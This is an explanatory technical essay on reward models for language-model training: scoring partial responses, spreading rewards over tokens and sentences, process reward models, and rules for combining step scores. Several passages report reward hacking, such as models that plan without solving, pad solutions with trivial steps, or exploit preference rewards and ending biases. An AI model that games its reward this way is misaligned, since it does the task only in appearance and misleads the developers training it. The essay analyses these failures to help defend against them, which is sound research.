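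Xie and colleagues also wanted consistent scores for partial responses. They trained a reward model on truncated and complete responses with a modified Bradley-Terry loss. To keep its scores in line with human preferences, they used a second reward model trained on full responses. If that second model has an ending bias, the bias could still affect the scores for partial responses.

The critic in PPO has the same task, so Nikulkov tried using the coherent model as both reward model and critic. Sharing one frozen model between the two roles cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. In another version, the critic had a small trainable add-on. The language model trained this way did not give better answers than one trained with ordinary PPO. Gemini 3 Pro preferred its answers in 33.7% of comparisons and those from ordinary PPO in 34.3%.

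### How a suffix moves the score

Nikulkov's examples show how the score changes over the course of a response. In one example, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response gives 10 where it should give 8. The coherent model's score falls sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the remaining numbers are correct. The recovery makes sense for a prediction of the final score, because the response might have made more mistakes after the first but didn't. The standard model's scores on the same text vary with no clear pattern. Another response gives all ten numbers correctly and then adds an eleventh, where the coherent model's score falls.

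The second example asks for the capital of Italy. A coherent model built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored five responses.

| Response | Course of the score |
|---|---|
| "Rome" | Highest final score |
| "It is Rome" | Dips at first, then rises sharply at "Rome" |
| "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" | Falls after "Rome", then partly recovers |
| "Rome, GA" | Falls after "Rome" |
| "Rome, also known as The City of Love" | Falls after "Rome" |

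The last two falls look justified. "GA" changes the answer to a town in the US state of Georgia, and the City of Love is not Rome's nickname. The Eternal City is a real nickname for Rome, yet the response that includes it scores lower than "Rome" alone. So does "It is Rome", where the extra words come first. This model seems to score shorter answers higher, whether the extra words come first or last.

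These comparisons do test ending sensitivity, because each is between finished responses that start the same way. But there are only a few, and Nikulkov did not score the Rome responses with a standard model, so we can't tell from them whether the extra loss terms made the final score more or less sensitive to endings.

### What the final score passes on

Standard models can score poorly at the midpoint of a response and still use the middle in their final scores. The midpoint state could contain a lot of information about quality that later tokens can use but the head, untrained at that position, can't. Making the middle states informative barely improved the final rankings of whole responses, which suggests that standard models weren't missing important information from the middle. On RewardBench 2, the coherent Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters did beat the standard one, 53.2 to 47.4,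 but the coherent 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its standard counterpart, 71.1 to 72.2.

A coherent score can also hide an ending bias. Suppose a response deserves a score of 5, the reward model adds an unjustified 0.9 for a stock closing, and 80% of similar training responses have that closing. Just before the closing, the expected final score is

5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 5.72

The score rises by only 0.18, to 5.9, if the closing phrase follows, and falls to 5 if the response stops without it. The two finished responses therefore differ by 0.9, but a developer who looked only at the first case would see a small, seemingly harmless rise.

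Because the final score is a fixed target, the new terms never pull it directly toward the earlier scores and could change it only through the shared backbone. If training could move both the final and earlier scores, a large jump at the end would raise the loss, so training would directly discourage it. This might reduce ending bias, but it would also discourage justified jumps, such as those for late corrections.

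Nikulkov tried the lookahead term with and without fixed targets on the Llama model and writes that final accuracy falls faster without them, but the reported figures mostly show the reverse. With a weight of 0.03, whole-response accuracy was 92.3% without fixed targets and 92.0% with them, and midpoint accuracy was 82.0% without and 80.3% with. With a weight of 1, whole-response accuracy was 83.8% without and 72.8% with. Unless the two sets of results have swapped labels, the version without fixed targets, which puts pressure on late jumps, loses less accuracy than Nikulkov suggests, so it would be a good candidate for the placement test.

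### Dividing the final reward by attention

An earlier method leaves the reward model unchanged and divides its score among the tokens afterwards. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the attention that the last token pays to each token in the reward model's top layer, average it over the layer's attention heads, and rescale it so that the weights a₁ to aₙ over the response add up to 1. With r as the response's score, token t receives

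β·aₜ·r

and the last token receives an extra (1 − β)·r. The setting β controls how much of the reward the method spreads out. The table shows a four-token response with a score of 2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| β = 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |

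The total is always 2, so a response that the reward model overrates for its ending stays overrated by the same amount, and best-of-N selection would choose the same response as before. Chan and colleagues prove that any policy optimal for the redistributed reward is also optimal for the original.

The split can still affect how a policy learns. Suppose a different fourth token raises the score from 2 to 3 while the weights stay the same. With β = 1, the fourth token's own reward rises by only 0.3, and the other 0.7 goes to the three tokens before it, even though they did not change. A bonus for an ending would therefore partly reinforce the body of the response.

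Spreading the reward across tokens helped training. With a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness prompts, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the ordinary method, 6.55 with attention weights, and 6.44 with the reward divided equally among all tokens. Most of the gain therefore came from spreading the reward rather than from how it was weighted. An AI judge preferred the attention-weighted model's answers to the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons. On longer movie reviews, ordinary training became unstable, while training with attention weights or an equal split stayed stable.

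Chan and colleagues point out that every share has the same sign as the final score. If the final score for the Fibonacci response were positive, the wrong 10 would earn a positive reward. A token's attention weight can also differ from its effect on the score, which was a problem for Zang's measurements too.

Two methods from 2026 measure more directly how parts of a response affect its score. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces each sentence with several variants and records how much the score changes. It uses these changes to divide the total score among the sentences, and a small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The main division stops at sentences because human preferences apply to whole responses, and splitting a noisy score too finely can amplify the noise. Every share has the same sign as the total, so no sentence can get a negative share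 when the total is positive. But the sentence replacements are close to a placement test, and averaging the score changes by position would show whether last sentences move the score more than first ones.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from a process reward model and estimates how much a step's score would change if a blank token replaced each token in turn. It computes all of these estimates with one forward and one backward pass through the model. Reinforcement learning with these token rewards matched the best accuracy reached by training on final answers alone, in a quarter to a third of the training steps.

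### Scoring each sentence

A sentence is long enough to make a claim, so its score is easier to interpret than a single token's. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, train a reward model to score sentences using only the usual labels for whole responses. Full stops also appear in decimals and code, so they use a separate segmentation model to split the response into sentences. They then insert a special token at the end of each sentence, where the reward model gives a running score. A sentence's score is the running score at its end minus the running score at the end of the previous sentence.

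For example, if the running score is 0 after the prompt and then 1, 3 and 2.5 after three sentences, the sentence scores are 1, 2 and −0.5. Adding them with equal weights gives 2.5, which is the last running score minus the prompt's. The prompt's score is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so with equal weights the method would be equivalent to an ordinary reward model.

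Qiu and colleagues therefore learn a weight for each sentence by comparing a vector from the end of that sentence with a vector from the end of the whole response. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the response's score would be

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.55

Weighting each sentence changes how a closing affects the score. Suppose a stock closing raises the running score by 0.9 and has a weight of 0.2. It contributes only 0.18 directly, whereas with an ordinary readout it would contribute the full 0.9. However, the closing also changes the vector for the whole response, which can change the weight of every sentence. Qiu and colleagues also want a sentence to have more weight when the text up to and including it is closer in meaning to the full response. At the last sentence, that text is the full response, so this favours late sentences, though training decides the actual weights.

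On RewardBench, the sentence-level model was 2.7 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data, and over 4 points more accurate on reasoning. Qiu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with sentence rewards. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the Llama model's answers on AlpacaEval with those of models trained in other ways.

| Source of rewards for the other model | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
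|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token-level reward model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence-level model, combined into one score | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary model, with sentence scores by subtraction | 76.5% | 59.5% |

Correcting for length removes most of the advantage over the ordinary reward model. The clearest result is in the last row, where Qiu and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, subtracted its output at the start of each sentence from its output at the end, and used the differences as rewards. This did much worse, as one would expect, because an ordinary reward model isn't trained on its outputs partway through a response.

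They also trained a version without the special tokens that averages the running scores at the ends of sentences. This resembles mean pooling, with the whole model trained for it. This version won 57.6% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model, but 49.8% after correcting for length, which is further evidence that averaging makes little difference to overall quality.

In one example from Qiu and colleagues, three language models answer a question about odd Christmas traditions, and all three end with a generic closing. The model trained on an ordinary reward model praises "warmth, unity, and goodwill", the one trained on token rewards recommends a book, and the one trained on sentence rewards suggests discussing the traditions with a friend. Qiu and colleagues label the suggestion to talk with a friend an engaging conclusion. One question is weak evidence, but scoring each sentence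 did not remove the stock closing here.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench tests intermediate scores on math solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for locating the first error in faulty solutions and one for accepting correct solutions. A model that locates the first error in 30% of faulty solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores 45, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower number. The table gives averages over four collections of problems, as Nikulkov reports them.

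| Model | Labels in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math process model, 72B | Every step | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math process model, 7B | Every step | 73.5 |
| Coherent Llama, 8B, math data | Final answers | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM on Llama, 8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | Every step | 42.1 |
| Attention shares from the coherent math model | Final answers | 24.7 |
| Coherent Llama, 8B, general data | Preferences | 23.7 |

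The comparison between 44.9 and 24.7 is unusually direct because both results come from the same trained network. Reading the head's output at the end of each step worked much better than splitting the final score into shares according to attention. This is probably partly because the shares all have the same sign as the final score, so when that score is positive, their running total can only rise, even across a wrong step.

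The top model is nine times as large as the coherent one, but its 7-billion-parameter version scored only 4.8 points lower, so size explains little of the gap. Step labels do not guarantee a good result, since the Skywork model was trained with them and scored lower than the coherent math model. The coherent model scored 21 points lower when it was trained on general preferences instead of math answers.

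Scores from different studies are hard to compare. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) report 40.2 for their own method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on final answers. ImplicitPRM scored only 32.5 in their tests, compared with 44.9 elsewhere, but they used a different base model and different data. In another experiment, they replaced the answer labels with one label per solution marking whether it contained any error. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then reached 64.3, close to the same model trained on step labels. A single label for the whole response can therefore teach a model to find wrong steps, provided the label describes the reasoning and not just the answer.

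In one failed attempt, they trained a model to output an error probability after each step and used only the highest one to predict whether the whole solution was wrong. The model soon learned to keep its outputs near zero until the last step of a wrong solution, where they jumped. The last output can use information from the entire solution, so it alone could be enough to achieve a low loss. Such a jump shows where the model signals an error, but the mistake itself may be many steps earlier.

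Jia and colleagues' main method treats a solution as wrong from its first error onward. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow later steps to fix earlier ones. Their model estimates the probability that each step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs invalid reasoning. If a step has a 90% chance of breaking a valid argument, the probability that the reasoning is valid falls from 1 to 0.1. If a later step has an 80% chance of repairing an error and no chance of adding one, it rises to

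0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

This gives a late correction a large effect for a stated reason. Step labels train the intermediate probabilities, and final-answer labels train the last probability and, through it, the earlier ones. The method outperformed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen process model by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

Scores at intermediate tokens still can't take later text into account, and some steps look wrong until later reasoning uses them. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a process model that writes an analysis of each step and can read the steps that follow. Adding those later steps cut the share of cases in which it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, while OpenAI's older o1-mini, used as a judge, scored 87.9. Scoring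 a step this way during a search takes extra computation, because the language model must first finish the solution.

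## What to score in a long chain of reasoning

Scoring gets harder as language models write more reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on an openly available reasoning model, describes a training run that allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536. The final answer may take only 50. With last-token pooling, a mistake near the start can lower the score only if information about it reaches the last token, which may be tens of thousands of tokens later. With mean pooling, the answer may have little effect on the score, because 50 tokens at the end of a 10,000-token response make up 0.5% of the average.

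Length also makes it harder to learn from a single score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* explains that when the whole response gets one score, the last token receives it as the reward and every earlier token receives zero. GRPO then gives every token the same advantage. If a solution has 40 correct steps and an error in the 41st, the update makes all 41 less likely.

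Process reward models give a score at the end of each step, but this may not fully avoid either problem. Some of them depend heavily on the final step, and developers still have to combine the scores into one.

### Process reward models that judge the answer

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team examined where process reward models give their lowest score in solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For four open reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the final step of a ten-step solution would do so 10% of the time.

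The right-hand column below comes from a separate test. It shows how often the reward model found the faulty step in solutions that had one but still reached the right answer, averaged over the four collections in ProcessBench.

| Process reward model | Lowest score on the final step | Faults found behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Over 40% | 13.9% |
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | Over 40% | 23.5% |
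| EurusPRM, stage 2 | Over 40% | 27.4% |
| Skywork, 7B | Over 40% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Much lower | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Much lower | 58.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the four models have drifted from judging the process to judging the outcome. They blame best-of-N selection, a test developers use to tune these models, because it only measures whether the selected answer is right. A model does worse on this test when it correctly gives a low score to a right answer reached through faulty steps.

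Their experiments with different training labels support this. Monte Carlo estimation, a cheap way to label a step, has a language model finish the solution several times from that point and counts how often it reaches the right answer. A reward model trained on these labels did best in best-of-8 selection, with 65.9% accuracy against 65.3% for labels from an AI judge and 64.9% for labels from people. On ProcessBench the order reversed, with F1 scores of 56.5 for the human labels, 46.5 for the AI judge's and 40.1 for the Monte Carlo labels, although the human-labelled set was less than a third as large as the others.

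However, the 40% figure is less damning than it looks. Monte Carlo labels train a model to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and an ideal estimate ends at 1 for a right answer and at 0 for a wrong one. Its lowest score would fall on the final step of every wrong solution, perhaps tied with earlier steps. The most common answer among eight of the Qwen model's responses was right 66.2% of the time, so probably at least a third of the individual responses were wrong. A perfect estimator could therefore give its lowest score to the final step in a third or more of all the responses. For a model trained this way, 40% is only modestly higher than expected, but it is a much worse sign in a model meant to identify which step is wrong.

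These models' choices also depended on more than the answer. Xu and colleagues found that removing either half of a solution made the two Skywork process models less accurate.

### Last, minimum, product and mean

Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92, and solution B has five scores of 0.85.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.92 | 0.85 | A |
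| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.85 | B |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.44 | B |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.85 | B |

Which solution should win depends on what the 0.30 means. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, solution A probably contains a mistake, and a good final step doesn't fix it. If each score is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, solution A looked unpromising at step three and then recovered. In that case the last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the five scores would count the same uncertainty five times.

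Zhang and colleagues make this argument for using the last score with models trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the minimum or product of the scores with the other models.

The product also penalizes length. Fifty steps of 0.98 have a product of 0.36, which is below solution B's 0.44 even though every step scores higher. That penalty would be right if each step carried an independent 2% risk of a fatal error. But 0.98 may just be the score the reward model gives any routine step, in which case the product mostly reflects the number of steps.

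The minimum has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one sound step in twenty a score of 0.70. A sound five-step solution has a 23% chance of containing such a step, and a sound fifty-step solution 92%. The mean errs in the other direction. If one of the fifty steps scores 0.30 and the others 0.98, the mean only drops from 0.98 to 0.97, even though that step may ruin the solution.

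A geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, removes the automatic penalty for length. It is 0.98 for the fifty steps, 0.85 for solution B and 0.73 for solution A. *Grounding the Score* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, tested it in best-of-8 selection against several other rules, including one in which weight increases linearly with each step. The geometric mean was best or close to best throughout.

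Zhang and colleagues tested the last score, the product and the minimum in best-of-8 selection. The table gives average accuracy in percent across seven problem sets, for solutions written by 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Process reward model | Last, 7B | Product, 7B | Minimum, 7B | Last, 72B | Product, 72B | Minimum, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
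| RLHFlow-DeepSeek, 8B | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 65.0 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Skywork, 7B | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| EurusPRM, stage 2 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen with Math-Shepherd labels | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen with human labels | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
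| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

The results only partly support the argument. On the smaller model's solutions, the last score was best for both Skywork models and for the Qwen model trained on Monte Carlo labels. It was worst for Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow-DeepSeek, which were also trained on Monte Carlo labels. On the larger model's solutions, the last score did not beat both alternatives for any reward model.

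On the smaller model's solutions, the EurusPRM models did about 4 points worse when selecting by the final step's score alone than when selecting by the minimum step score. This is surprising because they often gave the final step their lowest score, which makes the two scores identical.

Much of the last score's disadvantage comes from one collection, the science and mathematics questions of the MMLU exam. On the larger model's solutions to these questions, RLHFlow-DeepSeek's accuracy was 71.7% with the last score and 84.6% with the product. Over the other six collections, the two rules did equally well. MMLU questions are multiple-choice, so the final step may simply name an option, which gives a reward model little to judge.

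### How training exploits each rule

Selection picks among finished solutions, whereas training gives a language model time to learn to exploit a weakness in the rule for combining step rewards. The standard rule in reinforcement learning is to add them, so each step's return is its own reward plus all later rewards, often with distant ones discounted.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training with summed step scores collapsed almost at once. They give the example of a wrong solution with nine steps. The first three steps set out a plan and score well, while four of the other six have negative scores. The nine scores still add up to 2.54, so training strongly encourages the opening steps of a failed solution. Language models trained this way learned to plan without solving the problem.

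Their remedy replaces the sum with the minimum. In its strict form, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and every step after that gets 0. In practice they use a smoother version that multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight

e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

where a smaller T concentrates the weight on the lowest score. In the nine-step example with T = 1, every step's return becomes negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

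Under the strict rule, a stock ending after the worst step would earn no reward, however highly the reward model scored it. Neither would a late correction, so the rule suits solutions that never need one.

With the minimum, training on step scores matched training on checked answers in 30% as many training steps. Adding checked answers for just 10% of the problems gave the best model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. But in some runs, solutions shrank to a single step or none. In others, the answer checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

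Replacing the sum with a mean removes the direct reward for having more steps, but a model can still raise its score by padding. If solution A gained ten trivial steps that each scored 0.99, its mean would rise from 0.79 to 0.92 and it would beat solution B, but its minimum would still be 0.30.

Two experiments found this kind of exploitation. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions. When the reward was the mean step score, it approached its maximum of 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. Extra high-scoring steps diluted the bad ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) based 40% of the reward on the average step score and 60% on a verdict on the whole solution. Models learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps, and this reward did worst of those compared. Training with the verdict alone gave 41.1% accuracy on three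 sets of competition problems, compared with 44.0% for the best method that used step information.

Other designs are meant to limit these effects in advance. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, combines a score for the whole run with the mean step score, so a longer run earns no extra reward for its length. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a score for useful steps by a penalty factor for each kind of bad step. None of the factors can reach zero, so one kind of fault can't cancel the whole reward. A concise solution gains only if it keeps its useful steps.

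### Learning which step decides the outcome

All of these rules are fixed in advance. Jia and colleagues instead let training determine how much each step counts, using only a label for whether the final answer is right. Their reward model outputs an error probability pₜ after each step, for the solution up to that point. The error probability for the whole solution is

p̂ = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / (e^(p₁/α) + … + e^(pₙ/α))

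A large α brings the rule close to the mean, and a small α brings it close to the maximum, which picks out the worst step.

As a rough illustration, subtracting each of solution A's scores from 1 gives error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.08. Their plain average is 0.21. With α = 1, the third step gets 32% of the weight and the solution's error probability is 0.28. With α = 0.2, the third step gets 85% of the weight and the solution's error probability rises to 0.60. During training, a wrong answer would therefore mainly affect the score of the step that already looks worst.

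Every step keeps some weight, unlike in the failed attempt that used only the highest error probability. Jia and colleagues found that the softer weights beat other methods on average in two main tests:

| Test | Learned weights | Best alternative trained on answers or completions |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, Llama 3.2, 3B | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 40.2 | 38.1 |
| Best-of-N on MATH500, average | 55.2 | 54.2 |

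The gain is clear for the smaller model and slight elsewhere. The best-of-N figure is an average over three language models and three values of N. Majority voting scored 50.2.

The method comes with a proof that, under mild assumptions and with a small enough α, only the true step labels minimize the training loss. But the proof doesn't establish how small α must be, and the best value ranged across experiments from 0.03 on questions from many subjects to 1.0 on mathematics labelled only by final answers. A larger α helped on hard olympiad problems but hurt on grade-school ones.

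Some solutions also reach the right answer through faulty steps, so a "correct" label doesn't guarantee that the steps are right. Jia and colleagues simulated this by replacing some of the correct solutions in a carefully labelled training set with faulty ones, while keeping the label "correct". When they replaced a fifth of the correct solutions, the F1 score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

Long reasoning is harder to score because reasoning models often correct themselves. The method assumes that a solution is only as good as its weakest step, which doesn't hold when a later step corrects an error. Jia and colleagues propose scoring a graph of only the claims the model has not retracted. A drop in the error probability after a step would then count as an improvement. They have not tested this extension. Under this scheme, a late correction would count for a lot because it removes the error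 from the reward model's input.

### Spreading a step's reward over its tokens

A step in a long solution can have hundreds of tokens, and only a few of them may contain the mistake. To compare each token with a blank, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* approximates the token's influence on the step's score as

Iᵢ ≈ gᵢ·(eᵢ − e_blank)

where eᵢ is the token's input vector, e_blank is the blank's, and gᵢ is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as eᵢ changes. If the step's score is R, the token's reward is

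R + η·wᵢ·R

where wᵢ is the size of the token's influence as a share of the step's total and η is normally 0.5. Suppose a bad step has a score of −0.6 and just two tokens, with 75% and 25% of the influence. Their rewards are −0.83 and −0.68. Both lose, and the more influential token loses more.

Training adds these rewards to the usual advantage from checking the final answer. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of mathematics problems.

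| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Final answer and step scores | 50.6 |
| Final answer, step scores and token influence | 53.8 |

More than half of the gain came from dividing the reward within steps. The quality of the process reward model mattered almost as much, since accuracy fell to 50.0 with a weaker one. Using the sign of the influence, so that a helpful token in a bad step was penalized less, gave an accuracy of 52.6. The paper suggests that positive and negative contributions don't balance within a step.

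The trained model's accuracy was highest, at 53.8, when the blank was a padding token, and lowest, at 50.3, when it was the marker that ends a turn. The paper's explanation is that this marker signals a complete response, which the reward model is there to judge, so inserting it changes the score for reasons unrelated to the missing word. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models treat end markers differently from ordinary text, though the comparison didn't measure the reward scores themselves.

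### Scoring only the answer

Where a program can check the answer, developers can avoid these problems by scoring only the answer. DeepSeek did this for its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One rule checked the boxed answer to each mathematics problem against the correct one, or ran code against test cases. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write much longer reasoning, in which it checked its work and changed its approach more often, although neither rule directly rewarded this.

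*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because language models exploit them in long training runs and retraining them is expensive. A closing phrase can't influence a rule that compares the final number with the correct answer. Such a rule still puts all the weight on the ending, which is appropriate here because the ending contains the answer being checked.

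The drawback is that a right answer earns full reward however the model got there. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, estimated how often right answers come with poor reasoning. They gave 150 problems to 14 language models and had Gemini 3 Pro compare each step with a short list of claims that a correct solution needs. Of the 996 solutions with a right answer, 66 (6.6%) had a reasoning score of 3 or less out of 10.

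This score is harsher than a count of wrong steps because it includes two penalties. A solution loses up to 5 points if its first error comes early and up to 3 if its number of steps differs from the reference. For example, suppose a ten-step solution has an error only in its first step, and the reference has five steps. The solution gets 9 points for its nine valid steps, then loses 5 and 3, and finishes with 1. Some of the 66 may therefore have had mostly sound reasoning. The judge's scores also correlated at only 0.64 with human scores, so the judge may have missed bad reasoning in other solutions.

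Correct answers probably rest on faulty reasoning more often when the problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they had people check correct answers from a Qwen model. A reward based only on the answer would therefore reinforce faulty reasoning most on harder problems, where sound reasoning is hardest to find.

Answer-only scoring also provides no training signal on a problem when every sampled solution is wrong. Every reward is 0, so a nearly correct solution gets the same advantage, 0, as a nonsensical one. Step scores can still distinguish them, as can the token scores that Nikulkov's method learns from final answers. This may partly explain why adding token rewards helped more on competition problems than on MATH500.

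### How DeepSeek-R1 divides its output

Most requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, DeepSeek trained two reward models to score different parts of the output of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero.

| Quality | Part scored | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness in mathematics, code and logic | Final answer | Fixed rules |
| Helpfulness | Final summary only | Reward model trained on 66,000 pairs |
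| Harmlessness | Reasoning and summary | Reward model trained on 106,000 labelled responses |
| Consistent language | Reasoning only | Share of words in the target language |

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, scoring only the summary for helpfulness keeps the focus on what is useful to the user and interferes less with the reasoning. It also gives the reward model much less text to score, perhaps a few hundred tokens instead of thousands. But the summary is the end of the full output and has its own ending, so if the helpfulness model gives too much weight to endings, that bias would still affect the score.

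To guard against known biases, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness data at similar lengths and had the AI judge compare each pair four times, with the responses in random order. Even so, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

Harmlessness is different because a dangerous instruction is a problem wherever it appears. The safety model has to score the reasoning too, which is the hardest case for the readout. The helpfulness model was trained on examples of at most 8,192 tokens, and the safety model used the same training settings, but a response in reinforcement learning could be four times as long. If information about early text fades over such distances, a harmful passage near the start is the most likely to be missed.

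*SAVeR²* (2026) scores the safety of the reasoning separately. A judge adds 0.5 if the reasoning identifies every key risk in the request and another 0.5 if it contains nothing harmful. The judge must base both decisions on the reasoning alone, so a polite refusal at the end of the response can't make up for harmful detail in the reasoning.

### Choosing between the options

A developer can score the answer, the whole trace, each step, or several parts separately. The choice determines how much the ending can count.

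| What to score | Weight on the ending | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | All of it | Rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Whole trace, one score | Depends on pooling and training | Gives no indication of where a fault is |
| Each step | Depends on how the scores are combined | Training can exploit the rule |
| Separate parts | Set by the developer | Scores can offset each other |

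Step scores have little advantage over a good single score for choosing among finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues compared their 72-billion-parameter process model with an outcome model of the same size. In best-of-8 selection, the process model reached 69.3% on the smaller Qwen model's solutions and the outcome model reached 68.9%. On the larger model's solutions, the outcome model was ahead, 70.8% to 70.7%. The process model was much better at locating errors, scoring 78.3 on ProcessBench to the outcome model's 38.9. Step scores are therefore worth the extra effort mainly when a developer needs to know where a solution went wrong, as in training or in checking the reasoning itself.

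When the final answer can be checked, the best training results came from combining that check with scores for each step. The check limits how much reward a language model can gain by exploiting the reward model's errors, and the step scores help it learn faster. Using the lowest step score is safer than using the mean or the sum, unless the reasoning often includes mistakes that are corrected later. When the answer can't be checked, scoring the reasoning and the final response separately at least prevents one closing sentence from determining the score for everything before it.

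Developers need to be careful when adding separate scores together, because GRPO can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage. Suppose four solutions to a problem are all wrong, so each gets 0 for accuracy. One is entirely in the target language and the other three are 98% in it, so the total rewards are 1.00, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98. The advantages are then about +1.7 and −0.6, as large as if one solution had been right and the others wrong. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation would keep the advantages small when the rewards are this close.
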